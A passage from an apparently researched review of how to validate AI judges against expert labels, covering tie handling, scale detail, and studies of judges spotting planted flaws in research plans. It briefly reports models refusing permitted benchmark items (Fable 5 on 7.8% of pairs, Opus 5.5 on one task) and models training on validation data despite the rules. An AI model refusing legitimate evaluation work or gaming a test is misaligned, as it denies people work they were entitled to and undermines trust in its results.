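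An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, puts these causes into one equation:

O = F(Eθ)

θ describes which sets of labels raters would endorse after careful thought, such as "enough", "too few" or both. E adds lapses of attention. F describes how a rater who endorses both labels picks one. O, the result, is all that an ordinary study records, and many different combinations of θ, E and F could have produced it.

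Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable, because people and models may break ties differently. Suppose all the experts find both verdicts on the three-run plan defensible. If they tend to object when forced to choose, while the judge tends to accept, the study will record a disagreement where none exists. In the worst case across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, a judge chosen using forced-choice labels performed 31% worse than one chosen using the fuller labels.

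Showing experts the same item twice also helps, because an expert with a firm standard should give the same answer both times. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a paper on a new imaging method, cites earlier work in which pathologists reread biopsies they had diagnosed six months before. They agreed with themselves on 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS and only 53% of atypia. These figures are close to the participants' agreement with the panel, so much of the disagreement about atypia probably doesn't come from experts holding firm but different standards. The repeat readings can't show whether the pathologists were careless or the slides were borderline. Elmore and colleagues describe the features on the slides as a continuum that the categories divide, which would make some borderline cases unavoidable.

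### Turning several labels into one

Majority voting is simple and corrects many mistakes when experts err independently. If five such experts are each right 85% of the time, their majority vote is right 97.3% of the time. But voting gives a 3–2 split and a 5–0 verdict the same label, and the majority outvotes an expert who has noticed something the others missed.

Adjudication, in which experts discuss the items they disagree on, can correct the majority when a minority is right. One of the biopsies was mostly DCIS with a tiny area of invasive cancer. Two of the three panel members missed that area on their first reading, so a majority vote would have given the wrong diagnosis. When the panel met, it confirmed the invasive cancer. Discussion works well when someone can point to evidence, but without evidence it may only give a borderline case a firm label, perhaps the one preferred by the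 most confident person.

The third option is to keep all the labels. Of the 27 participants who read one slide that the panel called atypia, nine called it benign, 13 atypia and five DCIS. On a slide with invasive cancer, 28 of 29 agreed with the panel. A judge that calls the first slide benign agrees with a third of the pathologists, while a judge that calls the second benign agrees with none. With single labels, both would count as equal errors. Keeping the spread requires more labels per item, because three give only a crude picture of it. Any mistake that most experts share would also remain in the labels.

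Dropping disputed items makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it removes most of the test's fine distinctions. Of the panel's four categories, atypia would lose the most slides. A better compromise is to keep the disputed items, adjudicate those where someone can cite evidence, and report the judge's scores on unanimous and disputed items separately.

### Hard for people, hard for models

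In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts' disagreements also show where a judge is likely to fail. They used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen small open models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rated the same summaries.

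The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the quality of the summary, the strictness of the rater and how hard it is to score well on the criterion being rated. They counted an item as hard for a group if the group's actual ratings differed greatly from the model's predictions.

People and models agreed moderately on which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37) but less on which items were hard (0.15). Leaving out the crowd workers and the smallest models raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69, but the one for difficulty stayed at 0.09. For consistency, 75% of items were hard for models and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for models and 57% for people. People may have found it easier to agree on consistency because checking a summary against its article takes careful comparison but little taste.

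Some of the mismatch may be noise, since three experts' ratings only roughly show how hard an item is, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. Noise doesn't easily explain why the pattern reverses between consistency and coherence. The study covers one data set and small models, so stronger judges might find different items hard. If the result holds more widely, a developer who sends only the disputed items to human reviewers will miss many of the judge's mistakes on items that people find easy.

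### A judge that agrees with itself

A second reading is often less informative from an AI judge than from a pathologist looking at a slide, because the judge's second reading often can't differ from its first. Norman and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness, and the judges' average repeatability on MT-Bench was 0.943, where 1 is perfect.

Qwen 3 8B gave highly repeatable verdicts but favoured one position in about 69% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as repeatable and favoured one position in about 62%. Both orders were shown equally often, so an unbiased judge would favour each position 50% of the time. Five identical verdicts from Qwen are therefore very different from five experts voting the same way, because any mistake in the first verdict is repeated in the other four.

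The choice of labels also affects what a comparison can reveal. On JudgeBench, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench's preference labels, the three models scored 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46. Someone who relied on MT-Bench would have concluded that three generations of models had made no progress as judges. (Norman and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the newer ones may be better than these figures suggest.)

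They recommend that developers report kappa or alpha, test both orders, repeat each judgment at least three times and use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. The correctness benchmark matters most for resolution because the other checks can't show whether the labels are right.

### Can a judge replace one of the experts?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison between a judge and experts into a yes-or-no decision. At least three experts label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one expert and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that expert agrees with more of the remaining experts. With three experts, for example, the judge wins an item if it and the two remaining experts object to a plan that the left-out expert accepts.

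The test repeats this for each expert. The judge beats an expert if it does at least as well as the expert on a large enough share of items, according to a significance test that allows for how much cheaper AI labels are. A correction accounts for running several tests at once. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the experts. On nine of ten data sets, at least one of the six models passed with some prompt.

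A judge that passes gives labels about as close to the experts' labels as another expert's would be, but those labels may still be wrong. In the blind-spot example, the share of items on which an expert beats the 90% judge would be 12.6 percentage points higher than the share on which the judge beats the expert. That exceeds a cost allowance of 10 points, so with enough items the test would reject this judge, while accepting the 85% judge that shares the experts' blind spot.

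The test can't be used on many data sets, because different people label different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) works on these data sets. It repeatedly draws at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and compares Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, before and after. By default, the judge passes if the data show that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. Across 18 models, the judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set, or 95 when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough to run the test. In many of the passes, replacing a human label with the judge's increased agreement, which is further evidence against the ceiling.

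The 10% margin allows a larger drop in alpha where experts disagree more. If the human alpha is 0.9, the alpha for a panel with the judge can fall to 0.89 and still pass, but if the human alpha is 0.3, it can fall to 0.23. Omar and colleagues chose this so that one test could suit both objective and subjective tasks, and they advise against using it when alpha is below 0.2. In a test of fine distinctions, the standard is therefore loosest on the cases of most interest.

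### Correcting a score for known errors

A developer may need only an accurate average, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to get one from an imperfect judge. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, and p the share of all answers that it accepts. The corrected score is:

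θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a model that is right 50% of the time gets a raw score of 60%, and one that is right 80% of the time gets 78%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the models from 30 points to 18. The formula recovers the true accuracies, converting 0.60 to 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%, and 0.78 to 80%.

The developer has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from items with human labels. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 such items give a confidence interval less than 10 points wide, partly because the corrected score is zero and a score can't go below zero. For a model that is right half the time, 200 items split evenly between correct and incorrect answers would give an interval of about ±9 points, and narrowing it to ±5 points would take about 640 items. Lee and colleagues also tested judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between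 chatbots. None was accurate enough for its corrected scores to be more precise than scores from the same number of human labels used alone.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against measuring the judge's error rates once and applying them to several models. Suppose a second model is right only 45% of the time but makes more persuasive mistakes, so the judge rejects only 50% of its wrong answers instead of 70%. Adjusting its raw score of 68% with the old error rates gives 63%, which puts it well ahead of the first model, even though that model is right 50% of the time.

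The method also assumes that the human labels are correct and that experts agree or have already settled their differences. It corrects only the average and doesn't identify which individual verdicts are wrong, so it doesn't help with best-of-n selection or training, where each verdict counts.

### How many items?

About 100 items may be enough to decide whether a judge can stand in for an expert, but comparing two good judges takes many more. To tell a judge with 80% accuracy from one with 85%, using a separate set of items for each, a tester needs:

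n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900 items per judge

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

Comparing two judges usually takes far fewer items if both judge the same ones. Only the items that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better, and there are usually few of these because both judges find many of the same items easy. If the better judge alone is right on 10% of items and the worse judge alone on 5%, about 470 shared items are enough to compare them. Even if their mistakes were unrelated, about 900 shared items could replace 1,800 separate ones.

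Label errors push the required number of items back up. If one expert labels each item, and the experts are right 85% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the two judges' measured scores are 71% and 74.5%. The five-point difference shrinks to 3.5 points, and detecting it with separate sets takes about 2,500 items per judge. Taking a majority vote of three experts on each item recovers most of the loss but triples the cost of labelling. Adding items can't fix mistakes that the experts share, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong score more precise.

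These totals apply to each kind of flaw a tester wants to report on. A judge that scored 80% on the fifty or so data-leakage pairs in Ebadian and colleagues' set would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

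## How much detail does the scoring scale lose?

A judge that gives both the careful plan and the leaky plan 8 out of 10 may have missed the flaw. Or it may have slightly preferred the careful plan, but by too little to change a whole-number score. The first problem calls for a better judge, while the second may need only a better way of reading the judge's output.

### Choosing among four answers

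In Landesberg's study of best-of-n selection, GPT-5 scored four candidate answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, while the reference scores tied on 16% of pairs. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared GPT-5's top score, so the system had to pick between them at random.

The loss depends on which answers tie. In Landesberg's example of candidates worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a four-way tie yields 0.7425 on average. A judge that rules out only the worst answer raises this to 0.76, and one that narrows the choice to the best two raises it to 0.80. Landesberg reports recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves. For a tie between the best two, it is:

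(0.80 − 0.7425) / (0.90 − 0.7425) = 37%

GPT-5's actual recovery was 21%, and it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

Ties explain only part of the shortfall. When GPT-5 gave two answers different scores, it scored the better answer higher only 67.6% of the time. Some of the ties may have been reasonable, because three of the four candidates came from the same Llama model, two of them with the same instructions.

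### Variation between prompts and within them

A small example shows how GPT-5's correlation with the reference scores could be 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Suppose the reference scores are 0.9 and 0.8 for two answers to an easy prompt, and 0.3 and 0.2 for two answers to a hard one. A judge that scores them 90, 90, 30 and 30 has a correlation of 0.99 with the reference, but its scores don't show which answer to either prompt is better.

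To separate the two abilities, Landesberg splits each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's distance from that average. Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The other 26% and 19% lie within prompts. The contribution of within-prompt judgment to the overall correlation is therefore:

0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06

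The remaining 0.41 comes from differences between prompts.

Landesberg ran five other judges on a sample of 500 prompts, and all five had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. Recovery varied widely. GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, with a recovery of 69%, while Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.31 and 0.23, with a recovery of 19%.

### Comparing the answers directly

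Direct comparison removed most of GPT-5's ties on Landesberg's 7,000 pairs, and recovery, now for a choice between two answers, rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. (Both figures benefit from 500 pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad.)

GPT-5 gave some pairs of answers equal scores when it scored them separately, even though the reference favoured one answer. When it compared the answers in these pairs directly, its accuracy rose steadily with the reference gap, from 66.3% for small gaps to 94.1% for large ones. Random picks would have stayed near 50% at every gap. The judge's just-noticeable difference, the gap at which it is correct 75% of the time, lies between these small and large gaps.

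Landesberg blames coarse scores for much of the earlier loss, but another test in the study casts some doubt on this. Averaging five separate scores for each answer cut ties for first place from 99% to 29% of 500 prompts, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. If rounding had hidden a clear preference, averaging should have raised accuracy more, although five scores give only a rough average. Perhaps seeing both answers together helped GPT-5 find differences it had missed when scoring each one alone.

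Direct comparison also did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test with four candidates, where the judges compared all six possible pairs for each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores, over 100 prompts. GPT-5's was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with scores, over only 40 prompts. A larger analysis of 3,741 prompts favoured comparisons by 51.3% to 20.7%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons, so a developer can't assume that an advantage on pairs will carry over to choosing among several answers.

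The reference scores in the main study came with the data set and were not domain experts' judgments. The gains show that GPT-5 could detect differences recorded in those scores, but an expert might care about other differences.

### How many levels does a 0–100 scale have?

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three models score the same 15,406 answers in several formats, including accept or reject, 1 to 5 and 0 to 100. On the 0–100 scale, each model used between 33 and 37 of the 101 possible values. Depending on the model, 75% to almost 100% of the scores were multiples of five.

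Even a count of 33 values overstates the detail, because a value that appears twice counts as much as one that appears thousands of times. A better measure is the effective number of levels, which is how many equally used levels would produce the same rate of ties. If pᵢ is the share of answers that get score i, two answers picked at random tie with probability Σpᵢ², and:

effective levels = 1 / Σpᵢ²

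A judge that uses five levels equally often has a tie probability of 5 × 0.2², or 0.2, so it has five effective levels. A judge that gives 60% of answers a score of 85, 20% a 75 and 20% a 90 has a tie probability of 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.44. It uses three values but has only 2.3 effective levels.

By this measure, the 0–100 scale was equivalent to 7 to 10 levels. A related measure based on entropy, which weights rare scores more heavily, gave 9 to 12. The 1–5 scale was equivalent to 3.3 to 4.4 levels across the two measures, so twenty times as many numbers gave the judges two to three times as much detail.

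Those figures describe ties between answers picked from the whole collection, but answers to the same prompt can tie much more often. The 66.5% tie rate in Landesberg's data corresponds to only 1.5 effective levels. If GPT-5 had used its 20 or so values equally often within each prompt, about 5% of pairs would have tied, so the small number of values can't be the main cause. Instead, GPT-5 gave most answers to a prompt the same score.

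### A rank correlation that hides ties

Developers often check a judge with Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It takes the number of pairs that the judge and the reference put in the same order and subtracts the number they put in opposite orders. One version, tau-a, divides the result by the total number of pairs. The more common tau-b divides it by √(pairs the judge doesn't tie × pairs the reference doesn't tie). A judge with more ties has a smaller divisor, so the same positive difference gives it a higher tau-b.

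Suppose the reference ranks three answers a, b, c from best to worst, and the judge accepts a and b but rejects c. The judge orders two pairs correctly and ties the third, so tau-a is 2/3, or 0.67, and tau-b is 2/√(2 × 3), or 0.82. A system that uses these verdicts to pick one answer, and breaks the tie between a and b at random, will choose the best answer only half the time.

The table shows Gondara and colleagues' results for one judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The reference scores came from GPT-4. A random choice would match GPT-4's top answer 35.7% of the time.

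| | Accept or reject | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective levels | 2.0 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Prompts with a tie for first place | 78% | 60% | 45% |
| Tau-b | 0.548 | 0.527 | 0.515 |
| Tau-a | 0.222 | 0.344 | 0.384 |
| Chosen answer matches GPT-4's top answer | 50.5% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Accept-or-reject scoring has the highest tau-b, although it is the worst format for choosing an answer. The 0–100 scale does best on both tau-a and the share of correct choices.

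Gondara and colleagues then used DeepSeek's scores to select training data for a small model. Models trained on the selected answers often beat those trained on random ones, but the scoring format made no detectable difference. No format beat another according to more than one of the four judges that evaluated the results. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 3 to 5 points in win rate, so it does not show that the formats are equivalent.

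The formats selected largely different answers, and many selections may therefore have been good enough to train on. Losing detail matters more when a system has to choose between two particular answers, such as the careful plan and the leaky plan.

### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every score it could give, and in the usual setup it prints the likeliest. Suppose that a judge reading the careful plan gives 7 a probability of 10%, 8 a probability of 60% and 9 a probability of 30%. For the leaky plan, the probabilities of 7 and 9 are the other way round. The judge prints 8 for both plans, but the probability-weighted averages differ:

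careful plan: 7 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.3 = 8.2

leaky plan: 7 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 7.8

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested such averages on RewardBench. With a 1–9 scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the averages favoured the better answer in 72% of those ties. With a 1–99 scale, ties rose to 20% of pairs, and the averages favoured the better answer in 73% of them. Because GPT-4o read each answer separately, this is direct evidence that equal scores can hide a difference the model has detected.

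Asking for a short explanation before the score can remove some of this information. It cut the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities by more than half, presumably because the explanation had largely determined the score. GPT-4o's accuracy with averages hardly changed, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 79.3% without explanations to 72.7% with them. Both models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer models that reason at length.

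Averaging doesn't improve accuracy for every model. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that averaging raised Llama 3.3 70B's average accuracy across ten sets of paired answers from 76% to 80%, but lowered Qwen3 14B's from 74% to 64%. A simple classifier trained on Qwen's internal activations reached 78%. The activations therefore contained information about quality that the probabilities reflected poorly, though the classifier needed labelled examples.

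Averaging also brings a judge's scores closer to its own direct comparisons. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined averaging with a finer scale, which reduced conflicts between Llama 3.1 70B's scores and its comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs. More than half of the conflicts remained, so lost detail only partly explains why the two methods disagree.

### Scores that avoid the extremes

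Judges often leave much of a scale unused. Girrbach and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 70B gave even the worse answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. On a 1–5 scale, it scored the better answer higher in 36% of pairs and at least as high in 87.5%, so about half the pairs tied.

Essay scores tend to bunch in the middle instead. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), a Gemma model scored 12,100 English-test essays. It rated 42.3% of officially low-band essays too high and placed 27% of officially high-band essays in the medium band. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which judges also avoided extreme scores.

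The audit of Brazilian exam essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* found a similar pattern. On a 1,000-point scale, 12 judges averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them on the strongest fifth. But the human scores contain errors, and essays in the bottom fifth are more likely than others to have been scored too low by chance. Even an accurate judge would tend to score those essays higher than the humans did and the top fifth lower, an effect called regression to the mean.

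The audit checked for this with four sets of English essays that two people had scored independently. It used the first person's scores to group the essays by quality and the second person's to measure the judges' errors, so chance errors in the grouping could not affect the comparison. The judges still compressed the range on two sets, but not on the third, and on the fourth the pattern reversed. Compression therefore occurs in some settings, but the figures of 62 and 216 points probably overstate it.

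Squeezing scores into a narrow range doesn't necessarily change the order of the answers, but it loses detail when the judge also rounds. A judge that scores in multiples of five has 21 levels between 0 and 100, but only nine if it stays between 40 and 80. Stretching the scores afterwards won't separate two answers that both got 65. Showing the judge examples that people have already scored may help. In *MADRAG* (2026), such examples improved the scoring of very strong and very weak essays more than having several models debate the essays did.

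### What to do with a tie

A tie between two answers may be correct, or the judge's instructions may have caused it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested prompts that told judges to ignore citations. In each of 100 pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but only one had citations, and that one omitted or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the more complete answer in 91 of the pairs.

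Under a neutral prompt, GPT-5.5 always chose the more complete answer. Under the strictest prompt, meant as a stress test, it did so 2% of the time and called nearly all the other pairs ties. A less extreme prompt that put correctness first lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate to 71.5%. When the researchers used one call to rewrite the answers without citations and a second to compare them, all three commercial judges chose the more complete answer at least 97% of the time. The first call also listed any missing support, so it did part of the judging. On another 100 pairs that differed only slightly, both people and the judges usually called a tie.

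Equal reference scores don't prove that two answers are equally good. Brocai and Becker point out that two essays with the same whole-number grade may differ in quality by too little for the scale to record. When the order of such essays was reversed, Gemma-3-12B still chose the same one 78% of the time. It may have detected a real difference or consistently favoured something irrelevant, and we can't tell which from the grades. Testing whether a judge can distinguish tied answers therefore requires pairs with an independently established difference, such as a planted flaw.

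When a judge exposes its probabilities, a tester can start by comparing the averages. If the careful plans have higher averages than their leaky counterparts across many tied pairs, the judge detected the flaw while reading each plan alone, but the printed scores did not show it.

The next step is to rerun the tied plans as pairs, in both orders and with a neutral prompt. If the judge picks the careful plan well above chance, it can use the difference when given both versions. That may be enough for best-of-n selection, but it doesn't show that the judge would catch the flaw in a plan shown alone.

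Some judges will tie again when they compare two items directly. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested how models judge the relevance of documents to a search. The models called ties in about 24% to 45% of direct comparisons, and more often when the documents were close in relevance. When they chose a document, they were right at least 85% of the time. A tester should therefore also try a prompt that forbids ties. If accuracy stays near 50% over many pairs, the problem is probably the judge rather than the scale.

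## Can current AI judges spot flaws in research plans and proofs?

The strongest AI judges can now find most single flaws planted in a research plan when they also see the sound version. In Tampered ML, Claude Opus 5 chose the sound plan in both presentation orders for 77.9% of pairs, against 25% for random guessing. When it scored each plan separately, it gave the sound plan the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. How Ebadian and colleagues made and selected the pairs affects what these scores mean for real reviewing.

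### From a published paper to a flawed plan

The plans come from 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences selected for talks or special mention between 2024 and 2026. A language model turned an experiment from each paper into a list of facts about its data, procedure, measurements and controls, marking anything the paper left out as unspecified, and then wrote the list up as a plan. To make the flawed version, the model had to choose a flaw before editing the text, so that the edit would change the method and not just the style.

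Further model calls checked each pair. The original had to match the paper and make sense without it. The flawed version had to differ from every variant the paper reported, because papers often report several versions of an experiment and an edit could recreate one by accident. The edit also had to change what a researcher would do, and a reader had to be able to detect the flaw from the plan alone, without odd wording giving it away. A pair that failed a check was repaired once, and Ebadian and colleagues discarded it if it failed again.

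Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the flaws and did most of the checking, but as a judge it chose correctly in both orders on only 43% of the pairs. This is possible because planting a flaw on request is easier than noticing one. But anything Opus 4.6 misunderstood about method could have caused errors in the labels.

The most common of the eight kinds of flaw is the confounded comparison (20.5% of pairs), in which something else changes along with the thing being tested. For instance, a new training method might also get a larger model. A plan with a blocked mechanism removes the conditions under which the method could help, for example by testing a memory aid on tasks too short to need one. Other plans measure the wrong thing for their claim, give one method more tuning than its rival, or rely on a theorem whose conditions no longer hold (7.8%). The rest contain degenerate comparisons, circular evaluations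 or data leakage.

Stronger models beat weaker ones on every kind of flaw, but there is no such consistent order among the leading models. Small gaps between them mean little, because the margin of error is about 4 points even for the most common kind of flaw.

Claude Fable 5 is hard to rank because it declined to answer on 144 pairs (7.8%), in one order or both. It scored 79.6% on the remaining 1,714, or 73.5% overall if refusals count as errors. Ebadian and colleagues' headline figure of about 79% uses Opus 5's answers wherever Fable 5 declined. Handing refused cases to a second model is sensible, but the combined score doesn't measure Fable 5's own judgment. The 79.6% doesn't show that Fable 5 is the better judge either, because the pairs it refused may have been unusually hard or easy.

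### How good is 77.9%?

Some features of the test raise scores and others lower them. Removing easy pairs lowers scores in general, but especially for the models on the panel that did the filtering, because the filter is designed to remove pairs they judged correctly. This may explain some of the gaps between models.

Some labels are also wrong. From human reviewers' verdicts on 210 pairs, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the test is valid (95% interval 81% to 91%). Opus 5's accuracy on the valid pairs would be between 74%, if it matched the label on every invalid pair, and 91%, if it matched none of them. The true figure is probably in the upper part of this range, because the reviewers most often rejected pairs on which strong models had disagreed with the label.

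The reviewers' own first impressions are a warning about how fine these distinctions are. Before learning which plan was the original, each reviewer compared the two versions with the differences highlighted. They chose the original in 59% of pairs, chose the flawed plan in 35% and couldn't decide on the rest. Only then did they read a description of the flaw and rule on whether it was real. Of the 166 flaws they accepted as valid, 52 were in pairs where the reviewer had not picked the original. Those reviewers may have overlooked a real flaw, or a confident explanation may have persuaded them. With one reviewer per pair, the data can't separate the two. (The 59% is not a fair human score to set against Opus 5's, since the sample deliberately included many of the pairs that strong models had failed.)

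The biggest help the test gives judges is a matched alternative to compare each plan against, which real reviewers lack. A real proposal may also have several weaknesses that interact. When models scored plans separately, Opus 5 did best at 68.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.6%. Writing a grading rubric for each pair did not raise results to the level of direct comparison.

The formula for choosing between two cases converts 68.8% to a d′ of about 0.7. A judge with that d′ and a neutral criterion would catch 64% of flawed plans and object to 36% of sound ones. These figures may overstate the judge's ability, because the two plans in a pair share nearly all their other oddities. But the filter left mostly hard flaws, so a judge would do better on an ordinary mixture.

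Letting a model reason for longer raised its accuracy, with smaller gains at the top end. Longer reasoning did not make up for a weaker model. Opus 5 at its lowest effort setting matched or beat most other models at their highest.

### Seeing the flaw and choosing the flawed plan anyway

A model that favours the first plan it reads will sometimes choose the sound one by luck. Ebadian and colleagues checked how often this happened in the 8,781 cases where a model chose correctly with the plans in one order but not the other. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the model's reasoning for its correct choice and a description of the planted flaw, and asked whether the two matched. For a full match, the reasoning had to identify the same detail of the plan and the same change to it, and give the same explanation of the harm.

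The reasoning matched fully in 85.5% of cases. In another 14.4%, the model pointed to the right detail but gave a different reason, and in just eight cases it found no flaw. Two other models largely agreed with Opus 4.7 when they rechecked 160 cases.

Pointing to the right detail is weak evidence that a model spotted the flaw, because the two plans differ in only one place and a model that picked at random would probably cite that difference to justify its choice. A correct explanation of why the change does harm is better evidence. Opus 4.6 gave one in 801 pairs, 43% of the test, but chose the flawed plan in every one of those pairs when the order was reversed. It chose correctly in both orders on another 43%. If its reasoning was sound there too, Opus 4.6 could explain the flaw in about 86% of pairs but judged only half of those reliably.

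A judge can miss a flaw, or notice it and misjudge how serious it is. Ebadian and colleagues read the reasoning behind wrong choices and often found that the model had raised the relevant issue and then excused it. One model acknowledged that the flawed plan's captions leaked some of the answer, but it mistook detail for rigour and preferred that plan because it disclosed the leak, whereas the original left the procedure unspecified. Another treated a plan's agreement with common practice in the field as a sign that the plan was sound. Others repeated the flawed plan's own justification as if it were evidence.

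For one pair, a model objected to leaving failed cases out of a win rate when the original came first, but praised the same omission when the original came second. Some errors had other causes. In one case, a model claimed to remember the published paper, misquoted it, and chose the plan that matched the misquotation.

When a model judged a pair correctly in only one order, it was usually the order with the original first. Several models, especially the Opus models, also thought longer and reported less confidence when the original came second, even on pairs they got right in both orders. Ebadian and colleagues suspect that reading the flawed plan first affects how a model then judges the original, but they have no firm explanation.

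Hints helped the judges, and on the harder half of the test, naming the kind of flaw to look for helped more than saying only that there was one. This is consistent with judges noticing the flaw but giving it too little weight, since the hint indicates which of their many criticisms should decide the verdict. But the hint also narrows the search, so it would help a judge that had missed the flaw.

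### Better than experts at choosing experiments

In the same month, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reported in *TasteVal* that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than experts. The model had to improve a result on open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. It described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent wrote the program, ran it on a single graphics processor and reported back. This kept programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of processor time.

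Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, to do the tasks under the same conditions with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the standard. They measured how much processor time the expert and the model each needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of processor time and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

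Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differed widely between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

It may seem odd that models can misjudge a third of research plans yet outdo experts at research. This may be partly because Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in Tampered ML. But Opus 5 was tested in both studies, and it was about level with the best experts on a subset of four TasteVal tasks, with a multiplier of 1.12.

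The tests differ because in TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had already made most of the decisions that a planted flaw would spoil. They chose what to measure, split the data and kept the test set away from the model, and a monitor reviewed every proposed experiment. A model could hardly pick the wrong measurement or give a rival method too little tuning. It could still train on the validation data, which was the most common rule violation, but Jaffe and Sherburn threw out any submission that did.

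TasteVal also tells the model its validation score after each experiment, so the model can drop a bad idea after a few hours. A reviewer of a research plan isn't told when a comparison is confounded, and running the experiment won't reveal the problem, because a flawed experiment can produce an excellent score.

Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks to see how much the feedback mattered. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see their scores while they worked, so the lower figures understate how well the models would compare with experts who couldn't.

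TasteVal also found signs of weak judgment. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was luck. It could still do well, because a model that tries many things and keeps the highest score will usually make progress even if it misreads some steps.

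Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, found a similar gap between proposing experiments and choosing among them. Six models, including Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments at a time, then ranked them. A separate agent attempted every experiment, regardless of rank. Three AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. A model's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the first experiment the model had proposed. The study covers only seven papers, and any blind spots the AI auditors have could affect its results.

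Models do less well when they have to predict researchers' preferences. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, labelled by experienced researchers. Other researchers agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing on a test of 92 pairs. The proposals in each pair differ in many ways and the labels record preferences, so disagreeing with a label isn't necessarily a mistake, as missing a planted flaw would be.

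A model could therefore match an expert on tasks with a trustworthy score and still be unreliable at judging whether a new experiment would prove what it is meant to prove.

### Generous graders of proofs

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, but students and researchers write most proofs in ordinary prose, which somebody has to read. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with expert graders on such proofs. Five models attempted 272 university-level problems in ten fields, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral coursework, spent over 1,000 hours grading them on a six-step scale from 0 to 1. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven AI judges then graded the same proofs.

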